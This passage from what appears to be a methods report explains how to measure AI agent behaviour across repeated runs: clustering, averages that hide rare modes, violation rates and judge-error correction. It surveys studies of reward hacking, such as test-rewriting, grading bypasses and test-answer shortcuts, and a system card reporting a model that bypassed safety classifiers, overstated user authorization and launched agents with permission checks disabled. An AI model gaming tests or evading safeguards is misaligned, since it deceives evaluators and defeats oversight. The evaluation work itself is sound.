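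The two distances can disagree completely. Suppose a coding agent searches for the faulty function, reads it, edits it and runs the tests. The table compares this run with four others.

| Other run | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Search, read, edit, test, edit, test | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Edit, test, search, read | 0 | 1 |
| Search, read, edit, test, where the edit changes a test file | 0 | 0 |
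| The same run, with "edit library" and "edit tests" as separate actions | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If runs are compared by tool names alone, the run that rewrote a test is identical to the honest one, and no later calculation can separate them. Splitting "edit" into two actions makes them distinguishable. But rewriting the test still adds less edit distance than a second attempt at the repair (0.25 against 0.33), so an algorithm that groups runs by edit distance might sort them by the number of attempts. Jensen-Shannon divergence would work better, although it can't detect an agent that edits before it has read anything.

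For sequences of numbers, such as a robot's positions, a common choice is dynamic time warping. It matches the steps of two runs in order, but allows one step to match several in the other run. The cost of matching the first i steps of run x with the first j steps of run y is

D(i, j) = d(xᵢ, yⱼ) + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1)

where d is the ordinary distance between two states. A robot that visits positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and a slower one that visits 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 have a distance of 0. Time warping would therefore treat the fast and slow runs through the corridor as the same behavior. That is a disadvantage if speed matters, for instance when a robot arm moves near people.

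### The average distance is another mean

Suppose an agent has two tight modes, so that runs in the same mode are identical and runs in different modes are a distance D apart. If the minority mode has share w, two random runs come from different modes with probability 2w(1 − w). The average distance is therefore

average distance = 2w(1 − w)D

For a mode with a share of 2% and the largest possible distance, D = 1, this is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.039. An agent with only one mode would have almost the same average if any two of its runs differed in one step in 25. So an average of 0.04 could mean that the agent does something entirely different in one run in 50, or that all its runs differ slightly.

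The individual distances would distinguish these agents. For the first, about 96% of pairs have a distance of 0 and 4% have a distance of 1. For the second, every pair has a distance of 0.04. Only averaging the pairs hides this difference, because the mean is about 0.04 for both agents.

Ordinary variation makes the minority mode even harder to notice. If runs in the main mode differ by d₀ on average and runs in the minority mode by d₁, the formula becomes

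average distance = (1 − w)²d₀ + w²d₁ + 2w(1 − w)D

When d₀ and d₁ are both 0.13, the 2% mode raises the average from 0.13 to 0.16, a difference nobody could attribute to a second mode without looking at the runs.

The trajectory consistency scores of Rabanser and colleagues are averages of this kind. They compute two for each agent:

distributional consistency = 1 − average Jensen-Shannon divergence

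sequence consistency = 1 − average edit distance

Both scores are averages over every pair of runs of the same task, and then over all tasks. The 2% mode would lower each score by at most 0.04. The mean of the two scores makes up a third of the consistency score, and the rest comes from outcome consistency and a measure of how much costs vary. Consistency makes up a third of the overall reliability score, so the mode's effect on these two scores would lower overall reliability by less than half a percentage point.

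Scores for single tasks keep more of the information. With five runs per task, a single run from the minority mode makes 4 of the task's 10 pairs unusual, which lowers its consistency to 0.6 if D is 1. About 90% of tasks would include no such run, so the few low scores would stand out in a list by task, and someone could read the runs for those tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would obscure an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. The same reasoning applies to trajectory consistency when the unusual trajectory is the harmful one. They do note that varied action sequences make an agent harder to audit, and that consistency may not be desirable in open-ended creative work.

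A median hides even more than a mean. Flageat and colleagues extend the median absolute deviation (MAD) from returns to behavior. Such a measure could be the median distance of rollouts from a central rollout or the median distance between all pairs of rollouts. If the rollouts form two tight modes of unequal size, the first version is 0, like the MAD of the breakfast robot's scores. With a large number of rollouts, the second version is also 0, because more than half of the pairs come from the same mode. Their share is 1 − 2w(1 − w), where w is the share of rollouts in one of the modes. Both medians are therefore 0 even if the policy does something entirely different in 40% of the rollouts.

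For the median pairwise distance to be 0, the split between modes must be more uneven in a small sample than in a large one. If ten rollouts divide 6 to 4, 24 of the 45 pairs are from different modes, so the median is D. If they divide 7 to 3, only 21 pairs are, so the median is 0. With the 256 rollouts that Flageat and colleagues use for each policy, a division of 137 to 119 is enough to make the median 0.

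### Same tools, different arguments

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured both tool choice and the details of each call. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, producing 1,140 trajectories. The tasks included looking up contacts, scheduling meetings and calculating inventory value. The ten simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so any variation came from the models, which ran at temperature 1.

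Tool sequence similarity, which is 1 minus the average edit distance between lists of tool names, had a mean of 0.87. Argument consistency had a mean of 0.69. Yagubyan calculated it by matching the runs step by step and dividing the number of arguments two calls shared by the number that appeared in either. The agents mostly followed the same procedure but used different search terms, date formats and messages.

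The gap may be smaller than it looks. Calls are matched by step number, so one extra call near the start misaligns every later call. Two calls to different tools also count as having nothing in common. Argument consistency therefore falls when the sequence of tools changes, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had almost the same tool sequence similarity, 0.88 and 0.87, but Claude averaged 2.2 distinct tool sequences per task and GPT-4o averaged 1.6. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest similarity, 0.71, and averaged 3.3 distinct sequences. The number of distinct sequences is closer to the number of modes than an average distance is, but it counts two runs as different even if they differ only by one repeated search.

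Vague instructions made rollouts much less consistent. Argument consistency was 0.52 on requests such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, compared with 0.72 on clearly specified tasks. Tool sequence similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.89.

Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% first did so within two steps. Yagubyan suggests comparing an agent's first two tool calls with those of a reference run as a lightweight way to monitor it. This would miss the other 40% of divergences, and it is badly suited to an agent that tries an honest repair before it edits the tests.

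Yagubyan also found that consistent agents were more often correct, with 90.2% of runs correct where similarity was at least 0.90 and 61.2% elsewhere. Part of this difference may come from the grading, since a run counted as correct only if the agent had called every required tool. High similarity also doesn't rule out cheating, because an agent that rewrites the tests in every run has a similarity of 1. Argument consistency did not predict correctness, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless. That holds for tasks where "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact, but in the test-rewriting example, only an argument, the name of the edited file, distinguishes cheating from honest work.

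### Testing for more than one group

Before clustering runs, researchers can test whether the runs form more than one group. Hartigan's dip test, which Sahu and Pandey used on their training runs, needs a single number for each run, such as its score, its number of steps or its distance from a typical run. Applying the test to all the pairwise distances would make the p-value unreliable, because each run appears in many pairs.

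The dip test is bad at detecting rare modes. If the other runs form a single peak, a separate group with share w can create a gap of at most w/2 between the true distribution and the nearest single-peaked one, or 0.01 for a 2% mode. A sample of 100 values from a flat distribution usually has a larger gap by chance. So a high p-value is no evidence that a small group is absent.

Another approach is to fit a model with one bell curve and a mixture of two, and compare them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

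BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of runs and L is the likelihood, or how probable the model makes the observed data. The model with the lower BIC is better. One bell curve has 2 parameters, a mean and a standard deviation. Two bell curves have 5, because they need two means, two standard deviations and a weight. With 100 runs, the penalty for the larger model is higher by 3 × ln 100 = 13.8, so it has the lower BIC only if it makes the data more than 1,000 times as probable as the smaller model does.

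A small, distant group can easily achieve that, which makes BIC more sensitive than the dip test. But BIC compares how well bell curves fit, whereas the dip test checks for separate peaks. Run lengths often have a long upper tail, and two bell curves can fit a single lopsided group much better than one curve can. The calculation can also fail when a curve shrinks onto one run or several identical runs, because the likelihood then grows without limit. Programs prevent this by setting a minimum width for each curve.

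### Hierarchical clustering

Clustering algorithms assign each run to a group. Hierarchical clustering starts with every run in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one is left. The output is a tree that records the distance at each merge. To get a list of groups, the researcher cuts the tree at a chosen distance and ignores all merges above the cut.

The researcher also has to define the distance between two groups. If it is the distance between their two closest members, a chain of intermediate runs can cause separate groups to merge. Using the two most distant members avoids this but tends to break up elongated groups. The average distance between members of the two groups is a compromise.

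He, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this method on reinforcement learning agents in *Learning from the Test*. They trained a rival to each agent and searched for starting positions from which the rival earned more reward than the original agent. They then clustered the original agent's runs from these positions, using dynamic time warping on the states, and cut each clustering tree at 10%, 20% and 30% of its largest merge distance. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

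| Environment | Starting positions found | Groups, cut at 10% | Cut at 20% | Cut at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 3,752.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 105.6 | 100.2 | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) | 5,450.0 | 279.0 | 130.6 | 54.8 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 1,738.8 | 1,029.8 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| Walker2D | 1,543.2 | 1,505.6 | 1,111.2 | 445.2 |

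He and colleagues call each group a behavioral pattern. This is plausible in Mountain Car because thousands of runs form three or four groups at every cut. In Walker2D, the lowest cut leaves almost every run in its own group, and even the highest leaves an average of only three or four runs per group. Those counts depend mostly on how finely He and colleagues cut the tree. They attribute the difference between the environments to complexity, and a walking robot does have many more ways to move than a car in a valley. But the result does not establish that Walker2D has hundreds of distinct behaviors.

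The runs also began from different positions. Because both the agents and the environments were deterministic, repeated runs from one position would have been identical. Two groups may therefore reflect two kinds of starting position.

Cutting at a percentage of the largest merge distance can also let a single outlier merge distinct modes. Suppose an agent has two modes at a distance of 1, and one bizarre run is 10 away from both. The largest merge distance is about 10, so a cut at 20% is at about 2, and the two modes merge. Without the bizarre run, the same setting would keep them apart.

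### Groups as crowded regions

HDBSCAN, another widely used algorithm, looks for regions where data points are crowded together. It first calculates each point's core distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor. It then replaces the distance between points a and b with

the largest of core(a), core(b) and d(a, b)

Isolated points are further from all other points under the new distances. The algorithm builds a tree from these distances, discards branches below a minimum size, and keeps the groups that persist over the widest range of cuts. It labels the remaining points as noise.

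The researcher doesn't have to choose the number of groups, but the minimum group size has a similar effect. If someone clusters 50 runs with a minimum of 5, a mode that appears in only 3 runs will either be labeled as noise or merged into a larger group. With default settings, the standard program never returns exactly one group, even if all the runs belong together.

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) applied HDBSCAN to individual steps instead of whole runs. They collected up to 50 runs per task on three tool-use benchmarks covering customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. For each step, they joined the embedding of the agent's action to the embedding of the environment's reply. They clustered all the steps of a task by cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings, with a minimum group size of 5. Steps that HDBSCAN labeled as noise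 went into one extra group. Each run then became a sequence of group labels, such as 3, 3, 7, 1.

These labels retained much of the information about whether a run succeeded. For each task, Gill and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict success from which labels occurred in a run, ignoring their order, and tested it on other runs. Across nine combinations of benchmark and model, the probability that it ranked a random successful run above a random failed one was between 0.69 and 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Including the order usually made little difference.

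Gill and colleagues also tried averaging all the embeddings in a run. A classifier that used only this average to predict success scored between 0.77 and 0.93, and did better than the one with unordered labels in six of the nine combinations. Averaging over the steps of a run therefore lost little of the information useful for predicting success.

The study would be much less useful for finding test-rewriting. Gill and colleagues first ran each task ten times and dropped it if every run passed or every run failed. The agent with a 96% success rate would have a 66% chance of passing all ten, so they would probably never have clustered its runs. If they had kept the task, three of 50 runs might have contained a step that edited a test. Three steps are too few to form a cluster, so the clustering would have labeled them as noise, along with every other unusual step.

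### Strategies in reasoning models

A Dirichlet process mixture also leaves the number of groups open. It assumes that each group has a particular shape, usually a bell curve in many dimensions. Before the model considers what a run looks like, the run has some chance of joining each existing group and some chance of starting a new one. If n runs already have groups, then

P(join a group of size m) = m/(n + α)

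P(start a new group) = α/(n + α)

The researcher chooses α, and a larger value favors more groups. The data then change each run's probability of joining a group, because a run is more likely to join a group that resembles it. The output includes the probability that each run belongs to each group.

This method never rules out small groups, but its starting assumptions affect how many groups it finds. With α = 1, the expected number of groups before any data is included is about 5 for 100 runs and about 10 for 10,000. The method may also fit several bell curves to a single group that isn't bell-shaped, so researchers often have to merge some of the groups afterward.

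Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, clustered language models' solutions to mathematics problems. They averaged the model's internal activity over parts of each solution and fitted a Dirichlet process mixture to the averages. They then read correct solutions from the stable groups and merged groups that used the same general method, which left seven candidate strategies.

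They then tested whether they could make the model use each candidate strategy on new problems. They gave the model either example solutions, a short description of the strategy, or a placebo instruction of similar length and form that named no method. A candidate passed if the examples and the description both consistently moved new solutions toward its groups. Five of the seven passed. The descriptions had 88% of the effect of the examples, and the placebos had almost none.

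An intervention changed the behavior as predicted, which is better evidence than a tidy plot of clusters. Reading alone can mislead, since two candidates that had looked coherent to the researchers failed. The evidence covers only Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and Cui and colleagues read correct solutions, so they could have missed strategies that always fail.

On a given problem, the model usually concentrated on one strategy. When all its first attempts failed, switching to the best alternative strategy succeeded more often than making the same number of further attempts with the usual one. Cui and colleagues chose the best alternative after seeing the results, so this is an upper limit on the benefit of switching. They also trained models to explore several strategies. These models solved 26% of the held-out problems on which the original model had failed 16 times, compared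 with 17% for models trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Sixteen failures can therefore mean that the model kept trying one unsuitable method, which a success rate of 0 does not show.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define strategies by how solutions respond to training. Suppose a training step rewards solution j. The probability of another solution, i, changes too, because both depend on the same parameters:

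change in log-probability of i ≈ ηA × (Uᵢ · Uⱼ)

U lists how sensitive a solution's log-probability is to each parameter, A is the reward signal, and η is the step size. Two solutions belong to the same strategy if rewarding one makes the other more likely and both respond similarly, within a chosen tolerance, when other solutions are rewarded. On a set of mathematics problems, solutions that a language model had labeled as using the same method tended to make each other more likely when rewarded.

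Huang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about step size and solution length, that common training algorithms concentrate probability on a single strategy. They also prove that good accuracy across many problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies. In their experiments, accuracy rose for a long time and then dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to too few strategies remaining, so the rising average had hidden the earlier loss of strategies.

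As an early warning, they propose an index that compares G solutions:

index = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_G|² / (|v₁|² + |v₂|² + … + |v_G|²)

Each v is a version of U that is easier to compute. The index is about 1 for unrelated solutions and G for identical ones, and the alarm threshold is 1.013. In the plotted example, the index crossed the threshold early in training, well before accuracy collapsed. But the index is another average of pairwise similarity, since expanding its numerator gives 1 plus a sum over all pairs of solutions. It can show that solutions are becoming more alike, but not which strategy is disappearing.

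### Small clusters and clusters of systems

K-means requires the researcher to choose the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centers, assigns each run to the nearest one, moves each center to the mean of its runs, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Researchers often choose k with an elbow plot, looking for the point where adding another center stops reducing the distances between runs and their centers by much.

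In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that decides who may access a protected resource. It was instructed to reject users "that are unauthorized and untrusted", which could mean users who are both or users who are either. The researchers asked it 100 times about Trudy, who was authorized but untrusted, and got 98 valid runs. They extracted the workflow from the logs with process mining, which reconstructs procedures from records of events, and used k-means to cluster the embeddings of the final answers.

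Of the five clusters, one had 58 answers that would reject only users with both faults, and one had 37 refusals. The other three had a single run each, and David and colleagues treated them as negligible.

The researchers compared the wording of the large clusters and traced the disagreement to the ambiguous "and". They then added a rule that either fault is enough for rejection. In tests with four language models, accuracy rose from 50% to between 86% and 99%.

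Setting aside the three single runs made sense for repairing the ambiguity, but not for finding rare behavior. They may have been oddly worded refusals, or the agent may have granted access without checking anything. Cluster size doesn't distinguish these cases, but reading three runs takes only a few minutes. Together they made up 3% of the sample, a larger share than many rare behaviors that would worry a company.

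In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed a much larger collection of 64,380 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The runs came from 126 configurations, each combining a language model with a scaffold. They summarized each configuration with 16 features, such as its median number of steps and how often errors followed one another, and then used k-means to group the configurations into five clusters. One cluster contains configurations that explore at length, with a median of 44 steps, and another contains compact ones with a median of 10.

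Ma and colleagues wanted a stable description of a system, and a summary of hundreds of runs provides one. But a median hardly changes when 6% of runs are unusual, so summarizing removes most traces of an agent's rare behaviors before the clustering starts. Two agents in the same cluster have similar typical runs but may have very different rare ones.

The study also gives a good reason not to apply behavioral rules from one agent to another. Runs with fewer errors were more likely to solve the task in 47 configurations and less likely in 48. Averaging over all the configurations would suggest that errors hardly matter, even though they matter for many individual agents, in opposite directions. Ma and colleagues suggest that a long series of attempts after an error can mean that the agent is persistently repairing the problem in one scaffold and that it is stuck in another.

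### Groups in featureless data

The main objection to clustering is that it can return groups when there are none. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. K-means with two centers will divide them at 0.5 and place the centers at 0.25 and 0.75. The variance within each half is 1/48, compared with 1/12 overall, so the split accounts for 75% of the variance. Hidden Markov models have the same weakness.

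Researchers often judge a clustering by its silhouette score. For each run,

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

where a is its average distance to the runs in its own group and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other group. The score for the whole clustering is the mean over all runs. Ma and colleagues got 0.40 with four clusters and 0.32 with five. They chose five because four would have merged systems that find the fault before editing with systems that alternate between editing and testing. That is a reasonable choice for a description, but the data did not dictate it.

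The silhouette can't be calculated for a single group, so it can't show that there is only one. The overall score is also a mean over runs, so in a sample of 100, the silhouettes of two unusual runs can change it by at most 0.04. Choosing the number of groups with the best score can therefore easily merge a rare mode into a large one.

A null model is a better test. The researcher generates artificial runs that have no groups but otherwise resemble the real ones, puts them through the same procedure, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real data get a silhouette of 0.40 and the artificial data often score that high too, the clusters are not evidence of modes. For numerical features, the researcher can draw the artificial runs from a single normal distribution with the same means and correlations as the real data. For sequences of actions, the researcher can generate them from a single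 table that gives the probability of each action given the previous one. These runs diverge at random, without following separate plans.

Ma and colleagues used this idea in another part of their study, where they estimated how much of the variation between configurations depended on the scaffold. When they shuffled the scaffold labels at random, the labels still appeared to explain 33% of the variation on average, and 45% or more in one shuffle out of 20, so a figure of 40% could easily have arisen by chance. With the real labels, the scaffold explained 64% of the variation in the average number of steps. They did not apply the same test to their clusters.

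The null model has to preserve ordinary correlations between features, such as longer runs containing more errors. Shuffling each feature separately removes these correlations, so the real data may look more structured than the artificial data even if the real data form one continuous cloud.

Another common check is whether the groups are stable. The researcher clusters a random half of the runs again and counts how often two runs that shared a group still do. David and colleagues acknowledge that they never repeated their analysis on resampled runs, so they don't know whether it would find the same features. Groups can be stable without being real, since k-means would split the evenly spread scores at about 0.5 every time. The check can also miss a real group that is rare. If a mode appears in 2 runs out of 100, a random half will contain neither of them about a quarter of the time.

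These checks are therefore most useful for large groups. A group of one or two runs will rarely pass a statistical test, but it doesn't need to, because someone can read the runs. If the agent deleted a database in one of them, that happened whether or not the run belongs to a cluster. A practical procedure is to read a few runs from each large group and every run that is in a tiny group or labeled as noise.

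Reading the large groups also matters because a cluster can contain more than one behavior. If the honest repairs vary more among themselves than they differ from the runs that rewrote the tests, the 6 bad runs will be scattered among the 90 good ones, and a sample of three or four per group will probably miss them. If the agent rewrites the tests every time, clustering has no honest repairs to separate from the bad runs. When evaluators already know which behavior they are worried about, they can check each run for it more directly with a label defined in advance.

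## Labeling rule-breaking run by run

Evaluators decide in advance what counts as breaking a rule, then mark each run 1 if the agent broke it and 0 if it didn't. For the agent that rewrote the tests in 6 of its 100 attempts, the average of these marks is 6%. This is still an average over rollouts, but unlike the 96% success rate, it measures the behavior people are worried about.

### Writing and applying a rule

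One possible rule against test-rewriting is that the agent must not change an existing test so that it passes while the bug remains. To apply this rule, evaluators need the list of changed files and the edits. For a rule about honesty, they would also need the agent's final message to the user.

A program can detect some violations. For example, it could restore the original tests, run them on the agent's final code, and flag every run in which the original tests fail but the agent's versions pass. Such a check takes few resources, but it works only for violations that leave a trace in the files. For other rules, evaluators usually give the rule and the trajectory to an LLM judge, a language model that reads them and returns a label. People then read the runs the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest. The final report gives the number of runs, the share with a violation, and how serious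 the violations were.

How borderline runs are labeled can change the result a lot. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, describes a programming task on which the agent often assumed it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, though there were none to read. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the agent might have learned the habit by cheating in training, but acknowledged that it isn't clear whether the behavior is cheating.

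Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) used a different criterion in *BAITBENCH*. On one kind of task, agents often used test answers in ways the instructions prohibited, but the judges were told not to count this by itself if the submitted solution didn't rely on the answers. Counting every prohibited use would give a higher rate from the same runs.

### Turns, runs and tasks

A violation rate means little without its unit. Suppose an agent takes 50 turns in every run, where a turn is one action and the reply to it, and 1% of all turns break a rule. Then

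share of runs with a violation = (0.01 × 50) / (average number of violating turns in those runs)

Suppose an agent breaks a rule on 1% of turns across many 50-turn runs. If it breaks the rule either on every turn of a run or not at all, 1% of runs contain a violation, and those runs average 50 violations each. If each turn has an independent 1% chance of a violation, the share of runs with at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If no run contains more than one violation, the share is 50%. A company that gives each customer one run would want to know which case applies.

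*Read and Ignore* (2026) reports figures for both turns and runs. Kozachek and Srivastava gave ten language models the records of simulated public services, such as a city's participatory budget or a hospital's staffing plan. The prompt asked for a short summary of the files in a quarter of the runs and was open-ended in the rest, for example "Do what you want." The 2,400 runs had up to 50 turns each, 93,594 in total, and a program gave every turn one label.

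Agents created files or other artifacts in 3.7% of turns and set themselves tasks in 1.1%. If every turn had the same 4.8% chance of one or the other, about 85% of runs would include at least one such turn. Only about 36% of runs did (86.0% for the summary task and 18.7% for the open-ended prompts), so these turns were concentrated in a minority of runs.

The agents tested the limits of their environment in 0.7% of turns, mostly by reasoning about software imports that the system had blocked. Those roughly 650 turns could all come from 13 runs, or they could be spread over 650 runs, 27% of the total. The rate also depended on the prompt's wording. In a smaller test without the public-service records, one model went from about three such turns per run to almost none when Kozachek and Srivastava reworded the prompt without changing its meaning.

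Pooling different models hides even more. Across all models, the agent left a file that contradicted the records in 1.4% of open-ended runs. Nearly all of these cases came from Claude Sonnet 4, which did this in 13.3% of its runs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses another unit, the completion, which is normally one model response. During internal use, the model occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, it started other agents with permission checks disabled. But an agent may need hundreds of completions to finish one task. If each run had 200, a rate of 0.01% could affect up to 2% of runs, or far fewer if the violations were concentrated in a few runs.

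Some behavior can be identified only from a whole run. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each with a memory, a way to message the operator, and no task. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's output from one cycle became its input for the next. In 7 of the 18 runs the agent carried out projects, in 4 it experimented on its own thinking, and in 7 it philosophized about its own nature. A single message would often be too little to tell these behaviors apart, since an agent designing an algorithm may also comment on its own thinking.

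In three runs each, GPT-5 and o3 always carried out projects, Claude Opus 4.1 always philosophized, and Grok 4 did something different each time. Szeider describes some of the models as deterministically adopting a single pattern, but three runs are too few to establish that. A model that follows a pattern two-thirds of the time has a 30% chance of following it three times in a row.

Evaluators who repeat each task can also count the tasks with at least one violation. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks ten times each and breaks a rule in 10 of the 1,000 runs. If all 10 runs came from the same task, something about that task probably prompts the violation, and the task's designers may be able to fix it. If the violations are spread over ten tasks, the developer probably has to change the agent.

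### How often agents hack rewards

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) audited 1,300 attempts at very long software projects. They tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold on 20 tasks, with five runs per task. With help from an LLM judge, they gave every run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Honest work scored about 0, a first action that resembled an exploit scored about 0.3, and a deliberate bypass of the grading in the submitted work scored at least 0.85. 13.8% of runs reached the 0.3 threshold and 10.2% reached 0.85.

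The benchmark's defenses caught all 132 submitted bypasses, so none of these runs passed. They count as ordinary failures in the success rate, just as the rewritten tests counted as ordinary successes. A company with weaker checks would want to know about the attempts.

Prasad and colleagues gave seven agents machine-learning tasks in which they had planted an optional shortcut. Taking it raised the score on a public test but did not help on hidden data. In two of the three task families, an agent could also make honest progress. In the third, the data were random, so the honest conclusion was that there was nothing to learn. Two LLM judges labeled 1,258 runs, and on average they classified 57.1% as reward hacking.

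METR tested an early version of o3 on HCAST, which contains mostly software tasks, and on RE-Bench, which contains AI research tasks. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes tests on impossible tasks, where an agent can either admit failure or cheat. The online notes *Section 4a* and *Reward Hacking* reproduce the rates for coding and for using a computer's graphical interface.

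Rates vary widely within each evaluation:

| Runs | What varies | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long software projects, submitted bypasses | Model | 0% (MiniMax M2.7) | 26.0% (GPT-5.5) |
| Machine-learning tasks with a shortcut | Model | 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Machine-learning tasks with a shortcut | Task family | 16.3% (random data) | 82.5% |
| o3 | Task collection | 0.7% (HCAST) | over 30% (RE-Bench) |
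| Claude Mythos Preview, impossible tasks | Task type and prompt | 3.8% (computer use, with a warning) | 37.5% (coding, no warning) |

The overall rate of 57.1% differs by at least 15 percentage points from the rate in each of the three task families, which were 82.5%, 72.5% and 16.3%. In the software projects, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted 96 of the 132 bypasses, although they made only 400 of the 1,300 attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted one bypass in 200 attempts.

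Even one model's rate can combine different kinds of runs. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of rule-breaking on the machine-learning tasks, partly because it never recorded an experiment in more than half of its runs. Among the runs in which it did, the rate was 46.8%, close to GPT-5.4's 50.0%.

The scaffold may matter too. In a subset of failed runs that Desai and colleagues classified by cause, reward hacking accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures with an open-source scaffold and 24% with OpenAI's own. But Prasad and colleagues found no significant effect when they moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a different scaffold.

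On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked the reward in every run. METR suggests that rates were higher on RE-Bench than on HCAST because the agent could see the entire scoring function, because the tasks were harder, or because the scaffold was different. METR also used different detection methods for the two benchmarks. For RE-Bench, it looked for suspiciously high scores, then had people read every run in the three task families where this turned up cheating. Many of the attempts they found had failed, so scores alone would not have revealed them. HCAST scores can't exceed 1 and are often pass or fail, so METR relied on a language model to pick out suspicious runs. Some of the difference between 0.7% on HCAST and 30% on RE-Bench may therefore come from how thoroughly people read the runs.

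Warnings against cheating have had mixed effects. In the tests by Prasad and colleagues, a warning reduced the overall cheating rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. On Anthropic's impossible tasks, a warning lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 45.0% to 37.5% for coding but raised it from 24.0% to 31.6% for computer use.

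METR tried several warnings on one task, with 20 runs for each. Here it counted something slightly different, whether o3 described a plan to cheat in its first response. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 did so in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the designer probably intended. That is a difference of three runs, which could easily be chance.

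Prasad and colleagues observe that the same agent cheated in some runs and not in others on tasks with the same structure. They conclude that cheating is a random tendency that developers could reduce, not a fixed failure. This is plausible, but they generated new data for each repetition, so part of the variation may come from the data. Repeated runs on the same data would show how much the agent's behavior varies on its own.

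### How serious the violations are

A violation rate counts a small overcharge and a leaked customer record equally. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use two measures, which they base on an LLM judge's reading of each task:

compliance = share of tasks without a violation

harm score = 1 − average severity of the tasks with a violation

A violation of low severity counts as 0.25, one of medium severity as 0.5 and one of high severity as 1. If the agent breaks several rules in one task, only the most severe violation counts. Rabanser and colleagues then calculate a safety score by treating risk as probability times severity:

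safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

This score can hide a rare but severe failure, just as a success rate can. If one agent commits a single high-severity violation in 100 tasks and another commits four low-severity ones, both have a safety score of 0.99, since 0.01 × 1 = 0.04 × 0.25. The separate measures distinguish them, because the first agent has a compliance of 0.99 and a harm score of 0, while the second has 0.96 and 0.75.

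The harm score can also get worse when the agent improves. An agent with four low-severity violations and one high-severity violation has an average severity of 0.4, so its harm score is 0.6. If its developer eliminates the four low-severity violations, the harm score falls to 0, even though the agent now does less damage. Counts of violations at each severity level are harder to misread than either score, and they let readers apply their own weights if they don't accept that one high-severity violation is only as bad as four low-severity ones.

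Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. If safety were one of four equal parts of that score, a drop in safety from 1 to 0.99 would lower the total by only a quarter of a percentage point. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a violation of a hard constraint, which no improvement in consistency can offset.

Rabanser and colleagues applied the measures to airline customer service, with rules against unauthorized changes, incorrect charges or refunds, skipping identity checks, and giving in to customers who try to get around company policy. Incorrect amounts were the most common violation for every model. The newest models had markedly fewer violations, and severe ones were rare. But an incorrect refund may be an arithmetic mistake, so these rates combine incompetence with disregard for the rules. Safety scores also improved for almost every agent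 when the researchers removed the faulty tasks, which had probably made some agents look less safe than they were.

### Correcting for judge errors

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real violations it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of compliant runs it flags. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of 1,000 runs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It flags 9 of the 10 real violations and about 20 of the 990 compliant runs, so only 9 of its roughly 29 flags are correct. The judge labels about 98% of the runs correctly, but it flags about 2.9% of them, almost three times the true violation rate.

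Let R be the true rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. The flagged share, F, is

F = sR + f(1 − R)

Solving for R gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

R = (F − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which recovers the true rate of 1%.

The correction requires accurate values for the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f, and when violations are rare, it depends mostly on f. If the evaluators believe that f is 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected rate is 0.43%. If they believe it is 3%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. If they wrongly believe that s is 80%, the error is much smaller, with a corrected rate of 1.13%. But f is hard to measure this precisely. If people check 500 runs without violations, the estimate of f has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, which is more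 than half the violation rate the evaluators are trying to estimate.

For rare behavior, it's usually easier to read all the flagged runs. Reading the 29 flagged runs removes the false positives and leaves 9 confirmed violations. Dividing 9 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the true total of 10. The false positive rate no longer affects the estimate, provided the readers make no mistakes.

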